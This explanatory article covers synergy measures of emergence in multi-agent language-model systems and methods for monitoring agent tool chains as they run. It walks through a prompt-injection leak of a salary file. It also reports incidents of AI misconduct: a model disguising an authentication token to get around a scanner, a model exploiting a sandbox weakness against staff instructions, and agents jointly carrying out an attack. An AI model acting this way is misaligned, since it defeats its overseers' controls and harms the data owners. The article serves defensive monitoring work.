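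The *minimum rule* sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). The synergy is then whatever the pair provides beyond the better source, which is the best-single-tool rule applied to information. For sources that are fair coins, it gives these results in bits:

| Outcome to predict | One source | Both sources | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two coins differ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
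| A coin that both sources copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The faces of two coins, in order | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The number of heads | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Whether both coins are heads | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.5 |

The third row shows why researchers dispute the minimum rule. The rule counts one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy, because it compares only the amount of information each source provides, not the content. But the coins are independent and each reveals only its own face, so it seems more natural to count one unique bit from each.

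Williams and Beer's own measure instead takes the minimum separately for each possible outcome and then averages these minimums, but it gives the same strange answer for the third row. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that this measure does not fully capture redundancy.

The choice of measure can change the result considerably. Suppose a program has failed for one of three equally likely reasons. One checker detects only whether it was the first reason, and another only whether it was the second. Together they always identify the reason, which provides 1.58 bits of information. In an example with this structure, Williams and Beer's measure gives 0.33 bits of synergy, while the minimum rule gives 0.67.

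The *identity axiom* requires the natural answer for independent coins by setting the redundancy of two sources about their own joint state equal to the mutual information between them. But *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proved that no general decomposition can satisfy both this axiom and Williams and Beer's axioms while keeping every part non-negative. Researchers therefore have to drop at least one of these requirements, and they disagree about which. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a "multiverse" of formalisms.

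The fourth row matters most for AI tools. Each coin adds one head or none, whatever the other coin does, so the coins do not interact. There is still synergy, because someone who already knows how one coin landed can use the other to work out the exact total.

### Three tests of emergence

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, applied these ideas to systems that change over time. They call a feature of the whole system emergent if it helps to predict the system's future in a way that no individual part does. For example, suppose ten lights change at random at each step, except that 90% of the time an even number of lit lights stays even and an odd number stays odd. No single light helps to predict the next step, but knowing whether the number is even now gives 0.53 bits of information about whether it will be even at the next step.

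Riedl and Rosas, whose criterion for emergence came up at the start, recommend three tests based on this work.

To measure **unique information**, the analyst chooses a group-level variable, such as whether a count is even or odd, and calculates how much information it gives about the system's next state that the individual parts do not. This applies the definition directly, but it is rarely practical because it requires the statistics of the whole system.

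The **emergence capacity** test needs no group-level variable. For each pair of agents, the analyst calculates the synergistic information that their current states provide about their joint next state, then takes the median across all pairs. The test is based on a theorem that Rosas and colleagues proved, that a system has an emergent feature exactly when its parts have synergy about its future.

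However, the outcome here is a pair of states, as in the third row of the table. If two agents never interact and each just repeats its last action, the minimum rule can give a value of one bit for synergy. Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025), in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, found the same problem in a model of *random walkers*, points that move by random steps. For two independent walkers, the rule divided the information equally between redundancy and synergy. Connecting the walkers with a stronger spring reduced the synergistic share, which would reach zero if they were rigidly joined.

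**The practical criterion.** The analyst again chooses a group-level variable, V, and calculates how well its present value predicts its next value. From this, the analyst subtracts what each part predicts about that same next value:

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(Xₙ now; V next)].

For the ten lights, Ψ is 0.53 − 0 = 0.53 bits, so the test detects the pattern. But if ten agents always copy each other and never change, each predicts the group perfectly, and Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9 bits because the formula subtracts the same bit ten times. This kind of overcounting can hide real synergy, so a negative score is inconclusive.

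Rosas and colleagues saw this in a simulated flock of ten birds, with the flock's centre as V. When the birds avoided their neighbours moderately, Ψ was positive. When they did not avoid each other, they circled a slow-moving centre that was easy to predict. But every bird's position also helped to predict the centre, and Ψ was negative. Riedl and Rosas suggest using a newer version of the score, from *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026), to correct for the overcounting.

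A positive Ψ can also mislead, because walkers that do not interact can produce one. Liardi and colleagues calculated Ψ for the average position of such walkers. Their formula gives about 0.29 bits for ten walkers when the analyst uses their positions after two steps to predict the average after three. As with counting heads, the analyst learns more about the average from each walker's position when they already know the other nine. When Liardi and colleagues connected the walkers, Ψ fell. They conclude that a positive Ψ can indicate that the whole follows a predictable course of its own, but that its size does not measure how emergent the whole is.

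**Comparison with shuffled data.** Small samples also make unrelated things look related. Suppose each of two agents can be in one of two states. Even if they behave randomly, the pair's present and future states will appear to share about 0.06 bits of information over 100 steps, and roughly ten times as much over 10 steps. Analysts therefore shuffle the records a few hundred times, recalculate the score each time, and check whether the real score is higher than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

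A score above the shuffled baseline can mean different things, depending on what the shuffle removes. Swapping guesses between agents within each round keeps the group's total but removes any stable roles. Reordering the rounds removes the link between present and future, including each agent's own patterns over time, so a score above this baseline could come from agents that behave consistently without coordinating.

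### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested groups of language-model agents on a guessing game. In the main experiment, ten GPT-4.1 agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeds when the guesses add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot send messages, and they do not know how many others are playing or what the others guessed. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

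The game is hard because the agents get the same feedback and tend to react in the same way. Suppose the target is 87. If all ten agents guess 8, the total of 80 is too low. If they all move to 9, the total of 90 is too high, and they may go back and forth indefinitely. To succeed, some have to stay at 8 while others move to 9. The game does not show any advantage of using a team, since a single program that controlled the total could find any target from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses. Riedl intended it only as a test of whether agents can develop complementary roles.

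In preliminary games with 3 to 15 agents, each extra agent reduced the odds of success by about 8%. Riedl then ran 200 groups of ten in each of three conditions. The *plain* prompt explained the game and told agents to guess the midpoint of the remaining range first. The *persona* prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a quantum computing engineer who enjoys classical music. The third prompt added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them. Riedl calls this the *theory of mind* condition, using psychologists' term for reasoning about what others think.

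For the analysis, Riedl recorded each guess as high or low relative to a tenth of the target. The group-level variable was the group's error, the total minus the target. He replaced the unique-information test with one that measures how well three agents jointly predict the group's next error, and how much better they predict it than the best pair among them. He divided the joint prediction by the entropy of the error to get a measure he calls total stability.

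| Result | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Practical criterion above its shuffled baseline | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.02 |
| Total stability above its shuffled baseline | p = 0.98 | p = 0.86 | p < 0.001 |

The success rate did not differ significantly between the conditions.

With the practical criterion, the signal in any one group is too weak to show whether that group was coordinating. Only about 3.5% of the groups had a p-value below 0.05, although chance alone should produce about 5%. But when Riedl combined the p-values of all 600 groups, the result was highly significant (p < 10⁻¹⁶). Both findings can be correct if many groups score slightly above their shuffled versions.

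The prompts differed most clearly in stability. Three agents' current guesses predicted the group's next error better than the shuffled baseline only in the theory of mind condition. But three agents predicted almost nothing beyond the best pair, so the stability came mostly from information the agents shared. This condition also had the fewest groups with significant emergence capacity, so the groups that acted most like a unit did not have the most detectable synergy. Similarly, the tightly joined walkers had less synergy than the independent ones.

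Riedl also found more stable differences between agents in the persona condition than in the plain one, and the most in the theory of mind condition. Some agents consistently guessed higher or lower than others. The particular personas a group received made no detectable difference.

**Sensitivity to the analysis.** Riedl repeated the emergence-capacity test with three categories of guess instead of two. After he removed each agent's steady trend over time, the plain and persona groups had significant synergy and the theory of mind groups did not (p = 0.99). When he instead removed the behaviour expected of agents that search by halving the range without coordinating, only the theory of mind groups had significant synergy (p = 0.025). Riedl prefers the second analysis because it is designed to exclude ordinary responses to feedback. This is sensible, but the two analyses support opposite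 conclusions from the same data about which prompt produces synergy.

Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but their interaction did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). In this regression, each extra unit of redundancy multiplies the odds ratio for a unit of synergy by e^0.24, or about 1.27. Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs both a common direction and different roles. He measured synergy and redundancy only in the first ten rounds because groups that fail play for longer and have more time to develop patterns. About 23% of groups finished before then, and he weighted the rest to compensate.

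This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one interaction from a study with many analyses, and that result needs to be replicated. Riedl randomly assigned the prompts but not the levels of synergy. He estimated that the theory of mind prompt raised success by 3.4 percentage points through its effect on synergy, with an interval that just reaches zero.

The measure also makes an interaction between synergy and redundancy harder to interpret. The data determine the difference between the two, so any error in the redundancy estimate produces an equal error in the synergy estimate. Riedl used the minimum rule for this regression and describes it as conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy, but it then overestimates synergy by the same amount. Of all the rules under which redundancy can't exceed what either source provides, the minimum rule finds the most synergy.

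Riedl repeated the experiment with four more models. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 succeeded in 51% to 75% of games, depending on the model and prompt. Qwen3 often got stuck reasoning about feedback that seemed contradictory because the other agents had changed their guesses, so Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat the last guess if this happened. The small Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in at most 14% of games, and its groups mostly alternated between guessing too high and too low. Even these groups passed the emergence-capacity test when their results were pooled.

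### Should claims of emergence rest on this measure?

Riedl and Rosas argue that researchers who study the inside of a model, teams of agents, or people working with AI should share a criterion for synergy. In their view, these researchers mean such different things by the word that they cannot compare or dispute each other's claims. Information decomposition would give them a common criterion, under which a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. They add that, unlike claims about emergent abilities in larger models, this criterion "does not hinge on how performance is scored".

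Grading does change the result in the earlier example of a model that needs both search and an interpreter. Suppose a developer flips a coin for each tool to decide whether it is on, and measures synergy with the minimum rule. If only a complete answer counts, the score depends on whether both coins are heads, and the synergy is 0.5 bits. If each tool earns half a point, the score depends on the number of heads, and the synergy is 1 bit. The interaction term changes in the opposite direction, since it is larger under all-or-nothing grading.

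Under the minimum rule, synergy is positive whenever the second source adds anything to the better one. Riedl and Rosas could reply that only the sign matters, since synergy is positive in both cases, but two tools that solve entirely separate groups of tasks would then count as an emergent system. A stricter rule for redundancy would reduce the amount of synergy, but it would not help with the number of heads, where synergy exceeds redundancy by half a bit under any rule.

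The argument works better as a way to rule out ordinary explanations. Riedl and Rosas apply it to an experiment in which people answered questions with and without an AI. People also improved on questions that the AI could not answer alone, so they can't simply have copied its answers. On hard questions that neither could answer alone, the person and the AI also had little relevant knowledge in common. This reasoning is useful and does not require calculating a full decomposition. The definition is still generous, because Riedl and Rosas count the result as synergy even if the AI's questions merely prompt a person to write down something they already knew.

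They also describe research on *attention heads*, the parts of a language model that combine information from different words. Removing the most synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant heads did. This is stronger evidence than a score alone, because the researchers used the score to choose which heads to remove, and removing them had the expected effect.

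The number of parts in the decomposition grows from 4 for two sources to 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and almost 8 million for six. Riedl and Rosas consider the full calculation intractable from six variables onwards. Analysts of larger systems therefore usually look only at pairs, as Riedl did with emergence capacity. *Greater than the parts* (2021) also analysed only pairs, because efficient methods for three or more series of measurements were lacking. A test of pairs can miss effects that depend on three or more variables together. For example, if a light depends on whether the number of heads among three coins is even, no pair of coins reveals anything about the light.

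The practical criterion avoids this problem but needs a group-level variable, which the analyst usually has to choose. In the guessing game, the group's error is an obvious choice. There is no obvious choice for a team that writes market reports, and an analyst who tries enough variables will eventually find one with a positive score. The analyst also chooses what counts as a part, the length of a time step and the rule for redundancy. Riedl and Rosas ask researchers to report all of these choices, try alternatives, and check that their software gives the right answers for simple cases such as exclusive-or. Following this advice makes researchers' claims easier to dispute.

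All of the tests also need many comparable observations. A game with a fixed set of moves provides them, but an agent that reads a file, writes a program and then sends an email rarely faces the same situation twice. Sorting its actions into a few categories makes them possible to count, but may discard details that matter.

### From a measure to an alarm

Such a score would be hard to use for detecting when agents unexpectedly start working together. An operator would need to assess a single group while it is running, but Riedl's practical criterion gave a clear result only after he pooled hundreds of groups. Large systems also contain many pairs of agents to test. The roughly 1,200 agents on the message board in the Hugging Face incident formed about 719,400 pairs, so even a low false positive rate would produce thousands of false positives.

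To make an alarm plausible, the operator would have to decide in advance what to record about each agent and which group-level variable to watch, such as the number of agents that contact the same outside server. The operator would also need a baseline from the same agents doing the same tasks with no way to communicate. Shuffled data is a poor substitute for this baseline, because agents that get the same task or the same feedback can behave alike without any contact. Someone would also have to stage known cases of coordination and measure how often the score detects them.

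The operator should watch for synergy changing in either direction, because an alarm that responded only to a rise could miss the most worrying cases. Agents that copy one another's methods, as they did in the Hugging Face attack, become more alike. Their behaviour would probably become more redundant, so the synergy score could fall while an attack spread.

The score also can't distinguish useful teamwork from harmful teamwork. A research team that divides its reading well and a group of agents that divides up a break-in could produce the same number. At best, a change in the score could help an operator decide which logs to read first.

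If the logs look suspicious, the operator can test for coordination by blocking messages between some of the agents and checking whether their behaviour changes. Intervening can reveal effects that ordinary records hide. In the ordinary records of the two random walkers, a stronger connection meant a smaller share of synergy. When Liardi and colleagues started the walkers from randomised positions, a stronger connection meant a larger share, at least over short periods. Randomising the positions removed the similarity that had built up between the walkers and obscured the effect of their connection.

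## Monitoring chains of tools as they run

Many safety controls for AI agents check one tool call at a time, so they can miss harm that comes from a combination of calls. Suppose a company's assistant can read files and send messages, and a user asks it to summarise a supplier's proposal. The proposal contains hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them by opening the salary file and sending its contents to the supplier. A control that checks each call separately would allow both, because the user has permission to open the salary file and often writes to the supplier.

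A monitor can detect this leak only if it connects the two calls. It could use rules about the order of events, labels that travel with the data, a model that reads the whole trajectory, or a statistical comparison of the messages between agents. Each method needs different information in advance, and that information largely determines which unexpected effects the method can detect.

### Rules about sequences

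A simple rule for the example is that an agent that has read a private file needs approval before it sends anything outside the company. A *state machine* can enforce this. The monitor stores one fact about the session, called its state, and a table specifies what happens next:

| Current state | Agent reads a private file | Agent sends a message inside the company | Agent sends a message outside |
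|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Change to Private | Allow | Allow |
| Private | Stay in Private | Allow | Pause and ask the user |

Every session starts in the Clear state. When the assistant opens the salary file, the state changes to Private, so the monitor pauses the message to the supplier. If the assistant had written to the supplier before opening the file, the monitor would have allowed both actions, which is correct because the message couldn't have contained the file.

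Someone has to list the private files, the outside addresses and the forbidden order of actions in advance. The rule works even if nobody foresaw why the agent would break it, but it misses routes that nobody listed, such as a program that uploads the file to a website. It also misses the leak if one agent reads the file and another sends the message, unless both agents share one state. The rule causes false alarms too. For example, an assistant that has opened the salary file must ask before telling the supplier about a change of meeting room.

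*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, some conditions and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. The conditions can refer to the whole trajectory, but most of the rules in the tests apply to a single action or program. One flags a program that downloads something from an unapproved website and also outputs the result.

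In the main test, a coding agent received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories and tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. They flagged nothing in two categories, because the agent's programs did not contain the flaw that the instructions asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91%, which fits the paper's claim of more than 90%. Reviewers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless, so about one flag in six was false even though every instruction was meant to be risky. The test didn't measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary coding work.

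A second test, with an agent that controls a robot, did include safe tasks. The rules prevented every hazardous task, and the completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Each check took a few milliseconds, which is negligible for agents that run for 10 to 25 seconds.

The main work is writing the rules. Wang and colleagues wrote theirs from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the results show how well rules stop known risks. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a tenth of the coding examples, and those rules caught 87% of the risky code in the remaining examples. Some of o1's rules were too narrow. A rule against deleting important configuration files protected only the files and folders named in the examples.

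### Labels that travel with the data

Instead of listing forbidden sequences, a company can label each piece of data with the people who may read it. Suppose Ana and Ben may read the salary file, while Ana, Ben and the supplier may read the proposal. Anything the assistant derives from both may go only to people on both lists:

{Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ana, Ben, supplier} = {Ana, Ben}.

The supplier is not in the result, so the monitor blocks the message.

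*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft. FIDES also labels data as trusted or untrusted, and a combination is untrusted if any part of it is. One policy lets data go only to its permitted readers. Another allows an action with real consequences only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to take it.

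Applied simply, the second policy would make the assistant almost useless. Once the model had read the supplier's proposal, every later decision would count as untrusted, so it could not even send the summary to the colleague. FIDES avoids this in three steps:

1. A tool reads the proposal, and the system stores the text under a variable name. The model that plans the work sees only the name.
2. The planning model asks a separate model, which has no tools, to summarise the stored text. The system stores the summary under another name.
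3. The planning model tells the system to send the stored summary to the colleague.

The planning model never reads the hidden instructions, so they can't affect where the message goes. They can still affect the message's content by causing the separate model to write a bad summary. If the plan depends on the untrusted text, the separate model can give the planning model a yes-or-no answer, which limits the text's influence on the plan to one bit.

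The company must decide in advance who may read each item, which sources to trust and which actions have consequences, but it does not have to predict any sequence of tools. If the salary data passes through five tools that nobody has combined before, the monitor still blocks the last message, as long as every tool passes the label on. Labels are therefore the most reliable of these methods for stopping leaks through unexpected combinations.

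They do not cover indirect leaks. If the assistant books a meeting with the supplier only when the salary file shows a vacancy, the booking reveals the vacancy without copying anything from the file. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean banning almost every outside action after an agent has read private data.

A combination of data can also be more sensitive than its parts. Suppose everyone in a department may read a list of salaries by payroll number and a list of payroll numbers by name. Together the lists reveal what each colleague earns, but the intersection of the two labels still gives the whole department access. Such labels cannot block a joint effect in the data unless someone adds a rule for that combination.

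Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With GPT-4o as the model, an ordinary agent carried out 152 attacks and FIDES carried out none. A much simpler defence, asking the model to discard unnecessary tools at the start, reduced the number to 20.

The perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers marked as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks use. A company would have to decide which fields to trust without knowing which ones attackers would use. The benchmark's scoring also counted three attacks against FIDES as successful, but the researchers inspected them and judged that they had not really succeeded.

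The protection was expensive. These are the shares of user tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, without policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

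Averaged over the four environments, FIDES completed 50% of the tasks with policy checks, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent with checks and 84% for the ordinary agent without them. Costa and colleagues emphasise the 8-point gain, but a company that replaced an unprotected assistant with FIDES would see completion drop by 34 points. False alarms cause only part of this drop. Some banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file, which the policy is meant to prevent. The planning model also sometimes confused its variables. With o1, a better model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. The loss is probably smaller with current models, which are stronger than either.

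More recent systems extend labels to teams of agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes one called multi-CaMeL, in which agents pass trusted instructions through one channel and data from tools through another, so an agent that receives a file's contents does not read them as instructions.

### A model that reads the whole trajectory

A second model can read the user's request, the company's policy and everything the agent has done so far, then judge whether the agent is doing what the user wanted. In the example, the request mentions a proposal and a colleague, but the agent's actions involve a salary file and a message to the supplier. A capable monitor could detect this mismatch without a rule about salaries. It could also allow a harmless message about a meeting room, because it reads the message's content.

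The company only has to describe its limits in ordinary language, so this method can detect combinations that nobody foresaw, including ones that leak no data. It cannot detect anything missing from the record, such as the actions of a second agent. Its judgments can also vary from run to run, so it offers no guarantee like the one that correct labels provide.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that led the company to adopt this approach. During limited internal use, a model designed to work for long periods tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was solving. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and wrote code to rejoin them when the code ran. Each step could look acceptable by itself,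 but the model had written that it was trying to get around the scanner.

After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the model's trajectory as it develops. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. To test it, the company replayed a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all the misses to be low severity.

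This is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI gives no detection or false-alarm rate. The model did not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the replays, and the set included only kinds of failure OpenAI already knew about. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop. The command timed out before it took effect, so its low severity may be partly due to luck. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

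Monitoring a trajectory can take more compute than producing it. If an agent takes 100 steps of 500 tokens each, it produces 50,000 tokens, but a monitor that rereads the whole record after every step processes about 2.5 million. Rereading after every tenth step reduces this to 275,000, but the agent can then take up to nine more steps before the monitor reacts. Saving the results of earlier readings can also reduce the compute, although the monitor still has to take a growing record into account.

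*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a range of methods could predict from a partial record that a run would fail. The measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. The methods scored from 0.534 to 0.818 on 376 software tasks, and from 0.541 to 0.645 on 660 runs of tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Even with the complete record, the best score on tau-bench was 0.665.

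These tests concern failed tasks, which may be harder to recognise than a stolen file, but they suggest that having the full record is not enough. The researchers also found that a method's score can appear to reflect what happened in a run when it mostly reflects the run's size. On the software tasks, information about how the steps depended on each other seemed to raise the score by 0.147, but the gain disappeared when the researchers controlled more flexibly for run size.

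### Unusual messages between agents

Now suppose three agents share the company's work. One reads files, another writes drafts and a third sends messages. The file agent normally sends short extracts to the writing agent, which sends drafts to the mail agent. During the leak, the file agent sends a long table directly to the mail agent.

A monitor can detect this by treating the messages as a graph, with agents as nodes and messages as arrows. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (2025) gives each agent a new node in every round, so the arrows also show the order of events. The monitor learns what normal graphs look like and flags departures from them. For example, GUARDIAN, a system described in *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025), compresses the graph and then rebuilds it. The parts it rebuilds badly are likely anomalies.

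*BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train such a monitor without examples of attacks. The software converts each agent's output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then combines this list with the averages for the agent's neighbours and for the whole system. During training, it adds random noise to some agents' numbers and learns to distinguish them from the unaltered ones. In use, it scores each agent by how much it differs from the others and cuts the connections of agents with high scores.

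This method needs a record of normal work instead of a list of threats, so it can flag a new route or an unusual kind of message, whatever the reason. It will probably miss a leak that follows the usual route in ordinary-looking text. It may also flag a new project because the agents have never worked on anything similar.

Comparing agents with each other can even flag the wrong ones. Suppose seven of ten agents start doing the same harmful thing, and each pair of agents gets a similarity score of 1 if they behave alike and 0 if they don't. The seven have an average similarity of 0.7 to the group, while the three that kept to their tasks average 0.3 and look more suspicious. This matters for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, where most of the agents already active on the main message board joined in.

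A monitor can avoid this problem by comparing agents with earlier normal runs. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) compares their *activations*, the numbers inside a model as it processes text. An operator can record these only with access to the model's internals. The method uses test data to set an alarm threshold that balances false alarms against missed attacks. It also gradually updates its definition of normal as the agents work, leaving out any it has flagged. A slow change across the whole group could still come to count as normal.

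*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines a graph with rules and language models. Its monitor compares each path through the graph with a library of known attack paths and checks messages for suspicious content. In one case study, a malicious email caused an assistant to look up the user's calendar and send private details in a reply. The assistant sometimes checks the calendar for legitimate replies too, so the monitor could not identify the attack from the path alone. It also needed to examine the message and the information the assistant had requested.

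The monitor detected the attacks in both of the paper's case studies, but two cases are too few to estimate a detection rate. The researchers decided against treating every unexpected path as an attack because this would cause too many false alarms. Instead, experts review the list of attack paths and add new ones as they appear. This makes the alarms more useful, but it makes the graph less able to detect combinations that nobody has thought of.

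### Why most alarms are false

A monitor that does well in tests can still produce mostly false alarms, because harmful chains are rare. Suppose a company runs a million chains a day and ten of them are harmful. A monitor that detects 90% of harmful chains and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will raise nine true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, the company needs more than 100 people working eight hours a day to review them all.

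Improving detection hardly helps, since a perfect detector with the same false-alarm rate would add only one true alarm. For half of the alarms to be real, the company would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 9 in a million.

Alternatively, it can add a second stage of review. Suppose a slower and more careful model reads each flagged chain, confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones:

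| | Harmful chains | Harmless chains |
|---|---|---|
| All chains | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 9 | 10,000 |
| Confirmed by the second | 8.1 | 100 |

Now about one in 13 alarms is real, and people have only 108 alarms to read. The expensive model reads about 1% of the chains. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends this arrangement, in which fast rules filter what a slower language model reads.

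The second stage can't catch a chain that the first one missed, so the first monitor should be more sensitive than it would be on its own. If it detected 99% of harmful chains and flagged 5% of harmless ones, the second stage would confirm 8.9 harmful chains instead of 8.1, but the first would raise 500 false alarms instead of 100. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage one missed chain can do.

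This calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If half of the false alarms involve chains that would look harmful to any reader of the same log, the second model may confirm about 5,000 of them. The second model will be more useful if it has new evidence, such as the files involved or the user's answer to a question. The system from He and colleagues does some of this. When it finds a suspicious path, it rechecks the individual steps with a stricter setting, and if it still finds nothing wrong, it passes the case to security staff.

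A company can also monitor fewer chains. Suppose only 50,000 of the million chains have all three kinds of access that data theft requires, including nine of the ten harmful ones. Running the original monitor on only those chains would produce about 8 true alarms and 500 false ones before any second review.

The second stage also takes time. Pausing every flagged chain until someone reviews it would interrupt 10,000 harmless tasks a day, but if the chains keep running, the salary file may have left the company before the review ends. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent continue reading and drafting, but hold actions that it cannot undo, such as sending a message outside the company.

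Published tests are too small to show whether a monitor's false-alarm rate is low enough for such a company. If a monitor raises no false alarms in 1,000 harmless runs, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 false alarms a day. The company would need about 300,000 harmless runs without a false alarm to be confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. It could collect these runs from its own traffic by running the monitor silently for a few hours, although someone would have to check whether any alarms were real.

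### Watching for new capabilities

An assembled system may gain a dangerous ability before it does anything harmful. A monitor for harmful acts would not detect that ability, so the operator also has to measure what the system can do.

**Re-testing after a change.** The most important time to test is after someone changes the model, a tool, the permissions or the scaffold. For example, OpenAI staff told their long-running model to post the results of a training benchmark only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that was supposed to prevent outside access. Earlier models had given up on this step. The weakness was harmless until a model was persistent enough to find it, so the ability to get around the sandbox depended on both the sandbox and the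 model.

An evaluation that ended after half an hour would have missed this. Tests of the assembled system should therefore run for as long as real sessions do, with the same tools and permissions. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured the failures it observed in its incidents, so it built new tests from them. These tests help prevent the same failures from recurring, but someone still has to look for different ones.

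The operator can't retest every combination after every update, because adding an eleventh tool to a set of ten creates 1,024 new configurations. A reasonable minimum is to test the full system with and without the new tool, then use a covering array to try the tool with each of the others. The tests should include tasks that the old system always failed, because a new ability would first appear there. They should also include enough attempts to detect rare successes. If the new system succeeds at a dangerous task 2% of the time, the operator needs 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

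Reading the list of tools and permissions takes much less work than running the system, but it is not yet a good substitute. Zhao and colleagues tested whether automatic methods could identify unnecessary capabilities in 1,187 agent configurations before the agents ran. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged capabilities that are unnecessary with the share of unnecessary capabilities that are flagged. Flagging every capability scored 0.601, and the best method scored 0.695. In one part of the data, a rule based only on the order of the list got a perfect score because the necessary capability always came first, a clue that a company's real configurations would not contain.

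**Comparing live results with the expected score.** Between tests, the operator can check whether the system succeeds more often than expected from the scores of its parts. In the earlier example, the rule of independent failures gives an expected score of 62.5% for search and an interpreter together. Suppose the live system solves 72% of 2,000 similar tasks. If each of the scores used to calculate the expected score came from 400 tasks, the 9.5-point difference is more than three standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance.

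It could still come from easier tasks, or users may have learned to ask better questions. An operator also often does not know whether a live answer was right. To separate these explanations, the operator could regularly give the live system a fixed set of test tasks with known answers. It could also switch off one tool in a small random share of low-risk sessions and compare the results. This would directly measure the tool's effect on real work, but some users would get slightly worse service.

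An average can also hide a new ability. If a system starts to solve a kind of task that makes up one request in 1,000, its overall success rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points. So the operator should separately count successes on kinds of task the system had never completed before.

### When each organisation sees one part

Often no single company can see the whole chain. In the salary example, the assistant's provider might have a record of the tool calls, while another company stores the files and a third delivers the messages. The storage company sees an authorised user open a file, and the message company sees an ordinary message to a supplier. Evidence of the attack on Hugging Face was similarly divided, with the damage recorded in one company's logs and the agents' trajectories in another's.

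Deng, Gui and Zhang (2026) argue in *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* that monitors should follow a task across all the agents and services involved, record who delegated what, and let operators block, undo or isolate parts of the chain. One way to do this is to give each task an identifier that every service copies into its log. Investigators could then connect the file request to the message even if the two companies' logs had nothing else in common.

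The companies would also have to coordinate which records they keep. Suppose five services each keep a random 10% of their records to save money. If they choose independently, only one chain in 100,000 will appear in all five logs. If they all use the task identifier to decide which records to keep, they will have complete records of 10% of the chains for the same storage cost.

Companies can also pass labels to each other, but the receiving company has to enforce them, and the sender may be unable to check that it does. A dishonest service could remove a label or give its requests a new identifier. Sharing full logs would make this easier to detect but would also spread the private data that the monitoring is supposed to protect. Companies could share only the identifiers, times and labels at first, and request the contents when something looks wrong. Deng and colleagues list reliable identity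 and the tracing of data across services among the open problems.

Even complete logs might not reveal every joint effect. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents can coordinate in ways that look the same as harmless interaction, even to someone who can read every message. In such cases an operator would have to restrict what the agents can do together, for example by applying Meta's Rule of Two to the whole chain.
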